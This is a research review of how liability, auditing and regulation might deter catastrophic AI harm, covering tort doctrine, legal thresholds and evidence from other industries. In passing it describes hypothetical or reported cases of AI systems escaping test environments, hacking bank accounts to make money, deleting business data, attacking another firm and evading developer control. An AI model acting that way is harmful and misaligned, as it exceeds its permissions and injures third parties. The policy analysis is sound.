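# Liability, auditing and regulation as measures against catastrophic AI harm: what research has and has not established

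## What liability, auditing and regulation are meant to do about catastrophic AI harm

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, still largely decide for themselves how long to test a model before release and how tightly to guard it against misuse. Liability, third-party auditing and regulation give outsiders three ways to influence those decisions. Liability makes a developer pay for harm, auditing has an independent examiner check its safety claims, and regulation requires or forbids certain actions. All three have long been used in other industries, from nuclear power to corporate accounting, but there is little evidence on whether they would make an AI catastrophe less likely.

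### Why developers might take too little care

A developer earns the revenue from a more capable model, while people who never dealt with the company may suffer if the model contributes to a disaster. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who profit from the activity. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) was an early application of the idea to AI. It argued that a major AI disaster could hurt a large part of society beyond the company and its customers, and that some of those harmed might belong to future generations, who cannot penalise anyone. It predicted that AI companies would under-invest in preventing such harm. Kolt, a legal scholar who wrote in 2024 about rare, extreme risks from AI, adds that competition puts leading labs under pressure to outdo each other on performance whatever the social consequences.

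Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, acknowledge that several companies had begun to test for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards before any law required it. They worry about companies that do less, partly because one firm's carelessness can weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that developers may hold back useful models if they must pay for all the harm but cannot be paid for all the benefits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would rather subsidise the benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for part of the harm.

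Moral hazard, a narrower idea than externality, is the loss of caution that occurs when someone else bears the cost of a risk. A developer that is fully insured against lawsuits, or whose liability is capped by law, might test less. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which takes nuclear power as its precedent, still defends a cap, partly because a company's solvency already limits what it can pay.

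### Which harms count as catastrophic

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA).

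These numbers are legislative choices. An earlier version of the California bill used a figure of more than 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, began with a threshold of 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, but its amended version matches California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

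Researchers define catastrophic AI harm more loosely. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, lists cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control. A large cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model step by step fits this list but appears to fall outside California's wording, which covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. This division matters for deterrence because harm from misuse also depends on a decision by someone other than the developer.

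The harms also vary enormously in size. Fifty-one serious injuries meet the legal threshold, but much of the literature concerns thousands of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses. A finding about the smallest of these harms may not hold for the largest, where the loss exceeds what any company could pay.

### One release decision and three instruments

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and early tests suggest that it can write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The company can release the model now or hold it for three months to test it further and build safeguards. Waiting would cost $200 million in lost sales, but it would halve the chance, from 1% to 0.5%, that someone uses the model to do $100 billion of damage. (The figures are invented.) That reduces the expected damage by $500 million, so the delay is worth more to society than it costs.

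The developer faces a different sum. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lost customers and a lower share price, waiting saves it $50 million and costs it $200 million. It releases. More generally, a company that cares only about expected profit waits when

s × Δp × H > C

where H is the size of the harm, Δp the reduction in its probability, s the share of the harm that the company expects to bear, and C the cost of waiting. In this example s would have to rise from 10% to more than 40%.

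Liability is a way of raising s. It operates ex post (after harm occurs) and belongs mostly to tort law, the civil law under which injured people sue for compensation. Under a negligence standard, the developer is liable only for harm that results from its failure to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability applies even if it took all reasonable care. If the worm spreads after an early release, victims who sue in negligence must persuade a court that a careful developer would have run the extra tests, and a developer that did run them has a good defence. Strict liability removes that defence, which gives the company a reason to look for precautions beyond the customary ones. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States at present.

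Weil compares AI with climate change to explain why lawsuits have a role in dealing with AI harm, even though economists' usual remedy for pollution is a tax. Carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure, but nobody can trace a particular flood to them. With AI, an agency would struggle to put a price on the risk that a given training run adds, while victims have a better chance of tracing an actual injury to a particular system.

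A third-party audit changes what outsiders know about a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as a rigorous outside check on whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Auditors do this with extensive but secure access to information that the developer does not publish. If a developer announces that it has tested its model's ability to write computer worms and found the risk acceptable, a customer or insurer cannot check, because the test records are confidential and take expertise to read. An auditor can read the records, interview staff and report whether the evidence supports the claim. The report does not by itself delay a release, but it matters to the release decision if customers, insurers, investors, courts or officials would act on a bad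 one.

Regulation is mainly ex ante, meaning it applies before harm occurs. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe officials who set safety standards, monitor whether developers meet them and bring enforcement actions against those that do not. They also describe a licensing regime, in which a company needs permission before it develops or deploys certain systems. A regulator could require the three months of testing, or forbid the release until the results are in. A developer that breaches such a requirement faces a penalty, which Van der Merwe and colleagues class as ex post because it follows the breach. The developer can be fined for skipping the tests even if no harm results and it owes no damages.

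Early release leaves the developer $150 million better off, after subtracting the $50 million of extra risk that it bears itself. If the regulator catches one breach in four, the fine must exceed $600 million to deter early release. If an auditor's work raised the chance of discovery to three in four, a fine above $200 million would be enough. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, list this balance between the certainty and the severity of penalties among the factors that should shape any AI law.

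The arithmetic assumes figures of 1% and 0.5%, but no developer, court or agency knows the true values. Weil points out that every programme for reducing AI risk faces this difficulty, because each relies at least implicitly on some estimate of how large the risk is.

### From a rule to a disaster that does not happen

Each of the instruments has to work through the same sequence:

rule → the developer's expectation of enforcement → its precautions → the probability of harm → the harm itself

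A company makes its release decisions long before any verdict or fine, so those decisions depend on what its managers expect. Weil writes that the expectation of liability, rather than the actual awards, has to shape AI companies' decisions. Weil therefore wants legislatures to settle the liability rules in advance, since courts can decide them only when a case arrives. Managers must also know and understand the rules. Metzenbaum (2015), writing about environmental enforcement, treats awareness of requirements, understanding of them and motivation to comply as separate objectives in reducing incidents.

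A developer that expects enforcement may still respond badly. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is troubling when society depends on those companies to discover them. The developer with the worm-writing model might prefer not to run a test whose results could later be used as evidence in court.

Precautions also do not always make a catastrophe less likely. Three months of testing achieve little if the testers look for the wrong thing, or if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime. Weil, who favours liability more strongly than most, concedes that the cheapest ways of avoiding modest harms, for which a company could pay compensation, may do much less to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A company could therefore make its everyday operations visibly safer while barely reducing that risk.

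The last step is the hardest to observe. Even if the delay halves the risk of a worm from 1% to 0.5%, the most likely outcome is that no worm occurs, with or without the delay.

Researchers therefore tend to measure a proxy outcome, something earlier in the sequence, such as compliance or spending on safety, that stands in for the harm they want to prevent. Metzenbaum values compliance both because obeying the law matters in itself and because it is a step towards a cleaner environment with fewer and less serious accidents. Only the second reason bears on catastrophe, and it holds only if the law requires precautions that work. Researchers typically observe or model one or two steps of the sequence and assume the rest.

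### The kinds of evidence

Doctrinal analysis, the traditional method of legal scholars, uses statutes and past cases to work out what courts are likely to decide. Ramakrishnan's article is an example. This method can establish what the rule is and what a well-advised developer should expect from it, but it can't establish whether the developer's managers will follow the advice.

Economists use formal models to derive how companies with given goals would respond to a rule. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models the strategic interaction between the providers of foundation models and the firms that build on them. It illustrates the method's strength in exposing side effects that a legislator might miss, although it is not about catastrophe. The results of such a model follow from its assumptions, so how well they predict a real developer's behaviour depends on how well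 the assumptions describe that developer.

Comparisons with other industries draw on evidence of real behaviour, but they rely on analogy. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* uses the example of nuclear power to argue that AI developers should carry strict but limited liability for the most serious accidents, and that no one else in the supply chain should share it. Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so a regulator can write the necessary rules, whereas no one yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. The dispute is about whether the two technologies are alike in the relevant respect, so more data about reactors will not settle it.

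Expert elicitation is a structured way to gather informed opinion. For the RAND study, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 US-based experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures. Elicitation is the only method that covers the whole sequence from rule to harm, but it records what the experts believed, and they answered before California passed its law.

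Compliance data come closest to direct observation. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) screened reports of AI incidents from 2020 to 2026, retained 1,123 as relevant, and looked for signs that the obligations in various governance frameworks had taken effect. The study distinguishes documented compliance from an absence of evidence, and both from a legal finding of breach. Its sample consists of publicly visible failures, so it omits unreported harms and any disasters that precautions may have averted.

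Researchers using these methods do not observe the final step, in which lowering the probability of a catastrophe prevents one from occurring. Even in better-studied fields, researchers have to infer part of what happened. According to *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, estimating what a rule achieved requires knowing how firms responded to it and what they would have done without it. Before the rule takes effect, both are hypothetical, so analysts rely on models, conversations with industry experts and sometimes analogies from other industries. Making these estimates is harder when the technology is changing fast.

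## How the threat of a lawsuit changes precautions

In the standard economic model of liability, a company decides how much to spend on care by weighing the cost against the damages it expects to pay. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of chemical spills, use a version that Steven Shavell published in 1984. Let x be the company's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L the damages the company would then have to pay. It chooses x to minimise

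x + p(x)L

Each additional dollar spent on precautions reduces risk by less than the one before. The company therefore stops spending when one more dollar would save exactly one dollar in expected damages. If L equals the full harm to the victims, this is also the level of spending that is best for society.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer can spend $2 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 2%. Its expected damages fall from $5 million to $2 million, a saving of $3 million, so it buys the safeguards. Spending another $2 million to cut the chance from 2% to 1% would save only $1 million, so the developer would not spend it.

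If only half of the victims can prove their case, the first set of safeguards still costs $2 million but saves the developer only $1.5 million in damages. The developer therefore does without the safeguards, although they would protect the victims as well as before. Doubling the damages for those who win brings the saving back to $3 million. In general, if victims can recover only a fraction q of the harm, a court has to multiply the damages by 1/q to restore the incentive.

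The model also assumes that the developer knows its own risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to release an AI model may be those that judge it safest, however irrationally. A developer that estimated the initial risk at 2% instead of 5%, and expected the safeguards to reduce it by the same proportion, would expect to save only $1.2 million and would not buy them. It would therefore take too little care even if the damages were set at the right level.

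### What an injured person has to prove

The size of q depends mostly on the law of negligence. A claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the injury, and that the connection between the two was close enough for the law to recognise, which usually means the injury was foreseeable. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, treats misuse of a model by a third party as a further problem. It also stresses that tort law varies considerably from state to state.

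Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate the law with three hypothetical cases. In one, researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. In another, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a company releases a system without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he could not have built without it. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable in all three, but a claim against the developer would face a different difficulty in each.

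Duty is easy to establish for the escaped worm, because everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, even without a contract between them. It is harder to establish for the hacked bank accounts, because customers who lose their savings suffer no physical damage. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Some victims of a careless developer would therefore have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts close this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

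A court decides whether the developer breached its duty by looking at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice. If the developer violated a safety statute meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court will often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of a breach. With the escaped worm, the two sides would argue about whether the laboratory's containment was as good as a careful developer's. Judges and juries may find that hard to assess, and many of the experts who could help them have close ties to AI companies.

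The first lawsuits suggest that plaintiffs will at least look for such evidence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google. No court has yet ruled on the claim. Ramakrishnan expects victims of the most flagrant malfunctions to find enough evidence of carelessness, but expects the cost of finding it to reduce the value of their settlements and perhaps deter some from suing. Ramakrishnan proposes letting juries infer negligence from the malfunction itself.

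Causation is simple in the hypothetical case of the criminal's worm only because we assume that the criminal needed the system. A real plaintiff would have to prove it. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. A developer could also argue that the criminal would otherwise have used a rival's model, and this defence gets stronger as more models gain the same ability.

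An AI developer would struggle to argue that serious misuse of its model was unforeseeable, because experts have warned about such misuse publicly and many frontier developers acknowledge the possibility. Courts might still not hold the developer liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a pliable concept, and judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair. Courts have also protected gun manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. States could divide over AI developers as they have over gunmakers. This uncertainty matters for catastrophic harm because one of the central scenarios, in which a terrorist builds a biological weapon with a model's help, involves a third party misusing a product.

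Developers have few court rulings to guide them. The parties settle most viable tort claims before judgment, and a case that reaches judgment can take years or even decades. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first suits over harm from a chatbot. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, so it won't produce a final judgment on what a developer owes its users.

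### Negligence compared with strict liability

The arithmetic at the start of this section describes strict liability. Negligence gives developers a further reason to take care, because a careful developer owes no damages. Suppose a court would regard the $2 million safeguards as reasonable care. A developer that buys them spends $2 million and owes nothing more. If it skips them, it faces $5 million in expected damages, or $2.5 million if only half of the victims can prove their case, so buying the safeguards is cheaper either way.

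Under strict liability, if the same half of victims succeeded, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million without the safeguards and $3 million with them, including $1 million in remaining damages, so it would skip the safeguards. Negligence can therefore produce more care than strict liability when many claims fail. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because strict liability spares victims from proving breach and more of them should win. If more than two-thirds succeeded, the developer would buy the safeguards under strict liability too.

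How well negligence works also depends on the standard of care that courts set. If the standard is too low, a developer that meets it has no financial reason to do more. Alberini and Austin cite earlier economic work to conclude that neither strict liability nor negligence is better in general, even for companies rich enough to pay, because the comparison depends on how demanding the negligence standard is.

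US courts impose strict liability for activities they class as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either must compensate an injured neighbour, even if they took reasonable precautions. In classifying an activity, courts consider the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large.

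Most precedents weigh against adding AI to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts are reluctant to expand the list, and they generally apply strict liability for these activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement, an influential summary of tort law, excludes any activity in common usage. Ramakrishnan infers that the argument for including AI will weaken as more companies, in more countries, build models with dangerous abilities.

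A legislature could still impose strict liability for specified capabilities, but it would have to define them. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. The expected harm from releasing each model differs, and a court weighing reasonable care already takes that into account. For the most extreme capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, Ramakrishnan accepts that the label "abnormally dangerous" is plausible.

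Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. It has a reputation for being strict, but some of its tests closely resemble negligence, and how closely varies by state. No state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product. Even if they decide that AI models are products, product liability will not cover harm from a model that the developer uses only internally, from stolen model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), or from many open-source releases. It would not cover the worm that escaped from the laboratory, because the company had not sold anything.

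### Whether strict liability slows innovation

Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is more likely than negligence to make developers hold back useful models. Weil replies that strict liability would discourage innovation only where the risks exceed the expected benefits, and that it would encourage developers to invent better safety practices. A court applying negligence asks whether the developer followed well-established safety practices, so a developer that already follows them saves nothing in damages by discovering a better one. Under strict liability, the discovery would lower the developer's expected damages by reducing the risk of harm. Weil thinks this is especially important for AI, where the most valuable precautions may not have been invented yet. Weil adds that courts would find strict liability easier to apply, since they would not have to decide what counts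 as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan applies the argument to particular abilities rather than whole models. For example, a developer might earn $1 million a year by letting its model answer detailed questions about medicines. Users might gain another $10 million in better health, which the developer can't charge for, while the answers cause $3 million of harm. The feature would then leave society $8 million better off. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $2 million on the feature and train the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court that found the feature reasonable would impose no liability, and the developer would keep it.

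Ramakrishnan objects that the subsidies Weil prefers would not change this decision if they went to AI development in general, because the company would receive the money whether or not its model answered questions about medicines. Only a payment tied to answering those questions would help, and no agency could run such a scheme for the thousands of things a general-purpose model does. Ramakrishnan gives vaccines as an example of a beneficial product that liability has probably driven off the market. Vaccine research and supply recovered after Congress shielded the manufacturers.

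Weil and Ramakrishnan are partly discussing different decisions. Weil is concerned with which safety methods a developer looks for, and Ramakrishnan with which abilities it offers. Strict liability could improve the search for safety methods but worsen the choice of abilities. Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest for abilities that defenders need as much as attackers do, such as finding flaws in software, and much weaker for those with few legitimate users, such as designing a pathogen.

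They also disagree less about information than one might expect. A plaintiff who must prove carelessness has reason to uncover a company's internal deliberations, and the resulting publicity harms the company. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that reputational damage from lawsuits deterred companies more than the money they had to pay, and other work in which private litigants helped bring about car recalls. Strict liability would weaken plaintiffs' incentive to investigate. But the threat of lawsuits can also deter companies from investigating their own risks. To remedy this, van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, make such records count in the company's favour, or adopt strict liability for certain risks so that victims would not need the records to show fault.

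### The law at the end of 2026

California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants from using the AI system's autonomy as a defense. In the case of the hacked bank accounts, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had chosen to hack. It could still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the blame, so the law does not make anyone strictly liable.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. The closest bill in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, which would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability principles. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. Most state proposals concern harms much smaller than a catastrophe. A Michigan bill, for example, would let minors harmed by companion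 chatbots sue for damages, including punitive damages. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack that the company's AI agents carried out on another firm.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Companies will be strictly liable for defective products released from 9 December 2026, and member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. Where two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from either. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Only individuals can claim, for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a hospital trust or a government that bears the cost of a large cyberattack cannot claim under the directive.

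In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume a causal link. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on a developer's negligence.

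### How jurors divide the blame

Even a plaintiff who proves negligence may recover only part of the loss, because American juries often divide fault among several parties in percentages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this when one of the parties is an AI system, which cannot be sued or pay damages. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and gave each two of four short stories. The stories involved criminals who used voice cloning to fake a kidnapping, an AI agent that deleted important business data, a harmful weight-loss plan, and a leaked manuscript.

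The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the deployer (the company that offered the system). Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

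One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. Adding the system's share to the deployer's would have brought the deployer to 55%. The participant instead lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If each party paid only its own share of a $100,000 loss, the deployer would pay $30,000 instead of $55,000.

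This shift was unusually large, but its direction was common. Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 individual judgments, and in 71 of them (73%) some of that blame moved to the victim, the user or both. This figure depends on expecting the deployer to take on all of the system's fault. If one instead expects the remaining parties to absorb it in proportion to their original shares, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Nguyen and colleagues report both figures, and the result depends heavily on a legal judgment about who should answer for a machine.

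In the last stage, most participants learned of a rule under which a small change in percentages has large financial consequences. Under contributory negligence, for example, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. This stage tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the result they preferred. Few did. After learning of such a rule, participants moved across the critical threshold in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. When the four rules were pooled, findings that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a statistically significant effect.

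Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect full damages from whichever of them can pay. Joint liability would not have helped in the 23 judgments where blame shifted only to the victim. The participants also decided alone, from a paragraph of text, without lawyers, witnesses or fellow jurors, and the harms were personal or commercial misfortunes. The experiment provides evidence about one component of q, the share of a proven loss that reaches the company. It did not involve any companies, so it can't show whether developers anticipate such verdicts or take less care because of them.

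### Medical devices: what companies invent under pressure

Evidence on how companies behave has to come from other industries. Studies of medicine start from a change in legal or commercial risk and track what manufacturers invented afterwards. They examine how a company's expectations affect its precautions, using patents as a proxy, but do not measure injuries.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, begin with a small model that bears directly on the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan. A product earns an expected profit of b − rH, where b is the profit before liability, r the probability that the product injures someone, and H the expected legal cost of an injury. A company selling an old product can put effort e into developing a new one. It succeeds with probability e, at a research cost of e²/2. The best level of effort turns out to be the difference between the two products'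 profits:

e = (b_new − b_old) + (r_old − r_new)H

Higher liability increases research if the new product is safer than the old one and reduces it if the new product is riskier. Its overall effect on innovation therefore depends on which kind of product firms can develop.

The evidence is also mixed. A 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which Galasso and Luo review, covered large US manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Higher liability insurance costs were associated with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, and with less only when they were very high. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo examined US states that capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice suits between 1985 and 2005. Caps were associated with a 15% fall in medical device patents. The drop was largest in the fields where patients sue most often, which suggests that doctors with less to fear from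 lawsuits were less interested in buying safer equipment. The number of highest-quality patents did not decline.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make companies leave a market, as happened with medical implants. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many patients sued it, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont eventually won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, though it had earned only a few thousand dollars from these implants. Seeing this, other suppliers left the market. Galasso and Luo excluded the types of implant involved in the lawsuits and still found that patenting of implants fell substantially over the next five years compared with other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implants. A company that licenses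 a general-purpose model cheaply to thousands of businesses is in a position somewhat like DuPont's, and might also withdraw from risky uses instead of making them safer.

The clearest evidence of companies inventing new precautions comes from CT scanners, which build images of the body from X-rays. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that wrong settings had exposed more than 200 patients to up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The press covered this and similar accidents widely. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents for controlling, detecting or shielding against radiation with patents for other features of the same kinds of equipment. After the scandal, the safety patents rose by more than 100% relative to the others. Some of the new technology was simple, such as dose alerts, and some revived a long-neglected way of reconstructing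 images that allowed much lower doses but was slower and gave poorer pictures.

Weil hopes to encourage this sort of research, and companies that had nothing to do with the accidents did it too. But the liability rules had not changed. Hospitals and patients had become more afraid of radiation, and manufacturers responded to their demand for safer products. It also took a visible accident to create that demand. Buyers of AI models may have less reason to pay for safety when the people at risk are strangers.

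### Toxic spills: from the rule to the accident

In research on pollution, Alberini and Austin go further and connect a legal rule to the injuries it was supposed to prevent, although they had no data on what companies spent on precautions. The federal Superfund programme already made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst hazardous waste sites in the United States, but states had their own laws for less serious sites. Under these laws, 27 states held polluters strictly liable in 1987 and 40 did by 1995, while the rest relied on negligence. Alberini and Austin could therefore compare states with each other and over time, using a federal database of reported spills.

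The initial results seemed to count against strict liability. After adjusting for the amount of industry and other differences, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries from chemical spills as states without it. When Alberini and Austin controlled for all differences between states that did not change over time, strict liability was still associated with about 40% more injuries.

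The researchers suspected that spills and injuries had led states to adopt strict liability, rather than the reverse, and found that states with more of both in the past were more likely to adopt the rule. They therefore estimated each state's probability of having strict liability from its characteristics in the previous year, and used that probability in place of the actual law. The estimated effect then reversed, with strict liability reducing injuries instead of increasing them. In a separate check on the states that had the rule, injuries declined the longer it was in force, by roughly 10% over five years.

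The reversal is encouraging but calls for caution, because the method works only if the characteristics that predict the law have no other connection with current injuries. One of those characteristics was the number of past injuries, which may well reflect lasting dangers in a state's industry. For ordinary chemical accidents, the study supports a modest and gradual benefit from strict liability, beyond what the federal law had already achieved. Those accidents were frequent enough to count, whereas a similar analysis of AI catastrophes would have almost no events to study.

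The benefit varied with company size. In an earlier analysis, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin (1998) counted spills separately by type of chemical. The liability rule made no difference to the number of halogenated solvent spills. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small firms accounted for a disproportionate share of spills in the states with strict liability. A small firm can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of large damages deters it less. A large company may also find it cheaper to hand its most dangerous work to a small firm than to make that work safe. Similarly, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that many small firms entered the most hazardous industries after companies became liable for diseases that workers contracted from toxic substances.

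*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002), the final version of the spill research, found that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases, but that smaller firms were still associated with more releases in strict-liability states. Existing small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, so their number had not necessarily grown. The data rarely identified the company responsible for a spill, so the researchers had to infer this shift from state totals.

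In at least one well-documented case, a company transferred hazardous production to a smaller one that could not pay the resulting fine. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes from the plant occasionally stopped traffic outside. The Environmental Protection Agency decided in 1975 that the plant should be dismantled and the site decontaminated. It fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

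## Harms too large for any company to pay

The company fined $3.8 million owned only $32, so it could not pay. A frontier developer owns far more, but a large enough catastrophe would cause more damage than it could pay for. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how this affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000 either way.

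In the standard model, a company minimises x + p(x)L, its spending on care plus the damages it expects to pay. If its assets W are smaller than the damages L, it minimises

x + p(x)W

instead, and the size of the harm no longer affects its choice.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its new model carries a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. A $1 billion precaution would cut the risk to 0.1%. Society would avoid $4 billion in expected harm, four times what the precaution costs. The developer can lose only its $50 billion, so the same reduction in risk saves it $0.2 billion in expected losses, and it does not take the precaution. It would need more than $250 billion in assets before the saving exceeded the cost.

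Weil wrote in the magazine Noema that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer picks the second because it is more profitable. Shavell notes that a company may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Because it has only $100 million to lose, an electric utility might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

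### How large a harm is too large

*Regulation by insurance* means using insurers to supervise risky companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) counts frontier developers as judgment-proof if they could not pay $20 billion. Insurers could feasibly cover most of that sum. Friedman, a law student whose own remedy appears below, uses larger reference points: Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage, and Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

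A large developer could pay for many harms that meet California's $1 billion threshold, so the ordinary threat of damages would still give it a reason to take care. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the bill's findings, such harm could exceed what any victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure. The largest harms would also exceed what the developer could pay, and strict liability would not cover the shortfall.

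Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability. If a court would regard the $1 billion precaution in the example above as reasonable care, a developer would buy it if it had more than $200 billion in assets, rather than the $250 billion needed under strict liability. The developer with $50 billion still would not buy it.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence by citing the same advantage, using the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause $200 billion in harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that harm, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the developer, at $10 million plus an expected loss of $50 million in assets. If courts treat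 the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will spend the $50 million and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive programme too, which would be best for society. On these figures, though, a developer interested only in expected profit would rather run the basic programme and risk bankruptcy than spend $200 million.

The prospect of bankruptcy can also push companies toward more precaution. If a company goes bankrupt, victims can't claim the money it spent on precautions, so the company bears slightly less than the full cost of those precautions. Friehe and Tabbach, in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, show that judgment-proof companies may spend too much on monetary precautions as a result. For rare catastrophes the effect is tiny. A 0.1% risk of bankruptcy reduces the effective cost of the $1 billion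 precaution by about $1 million.

### Making developers pay for near misses

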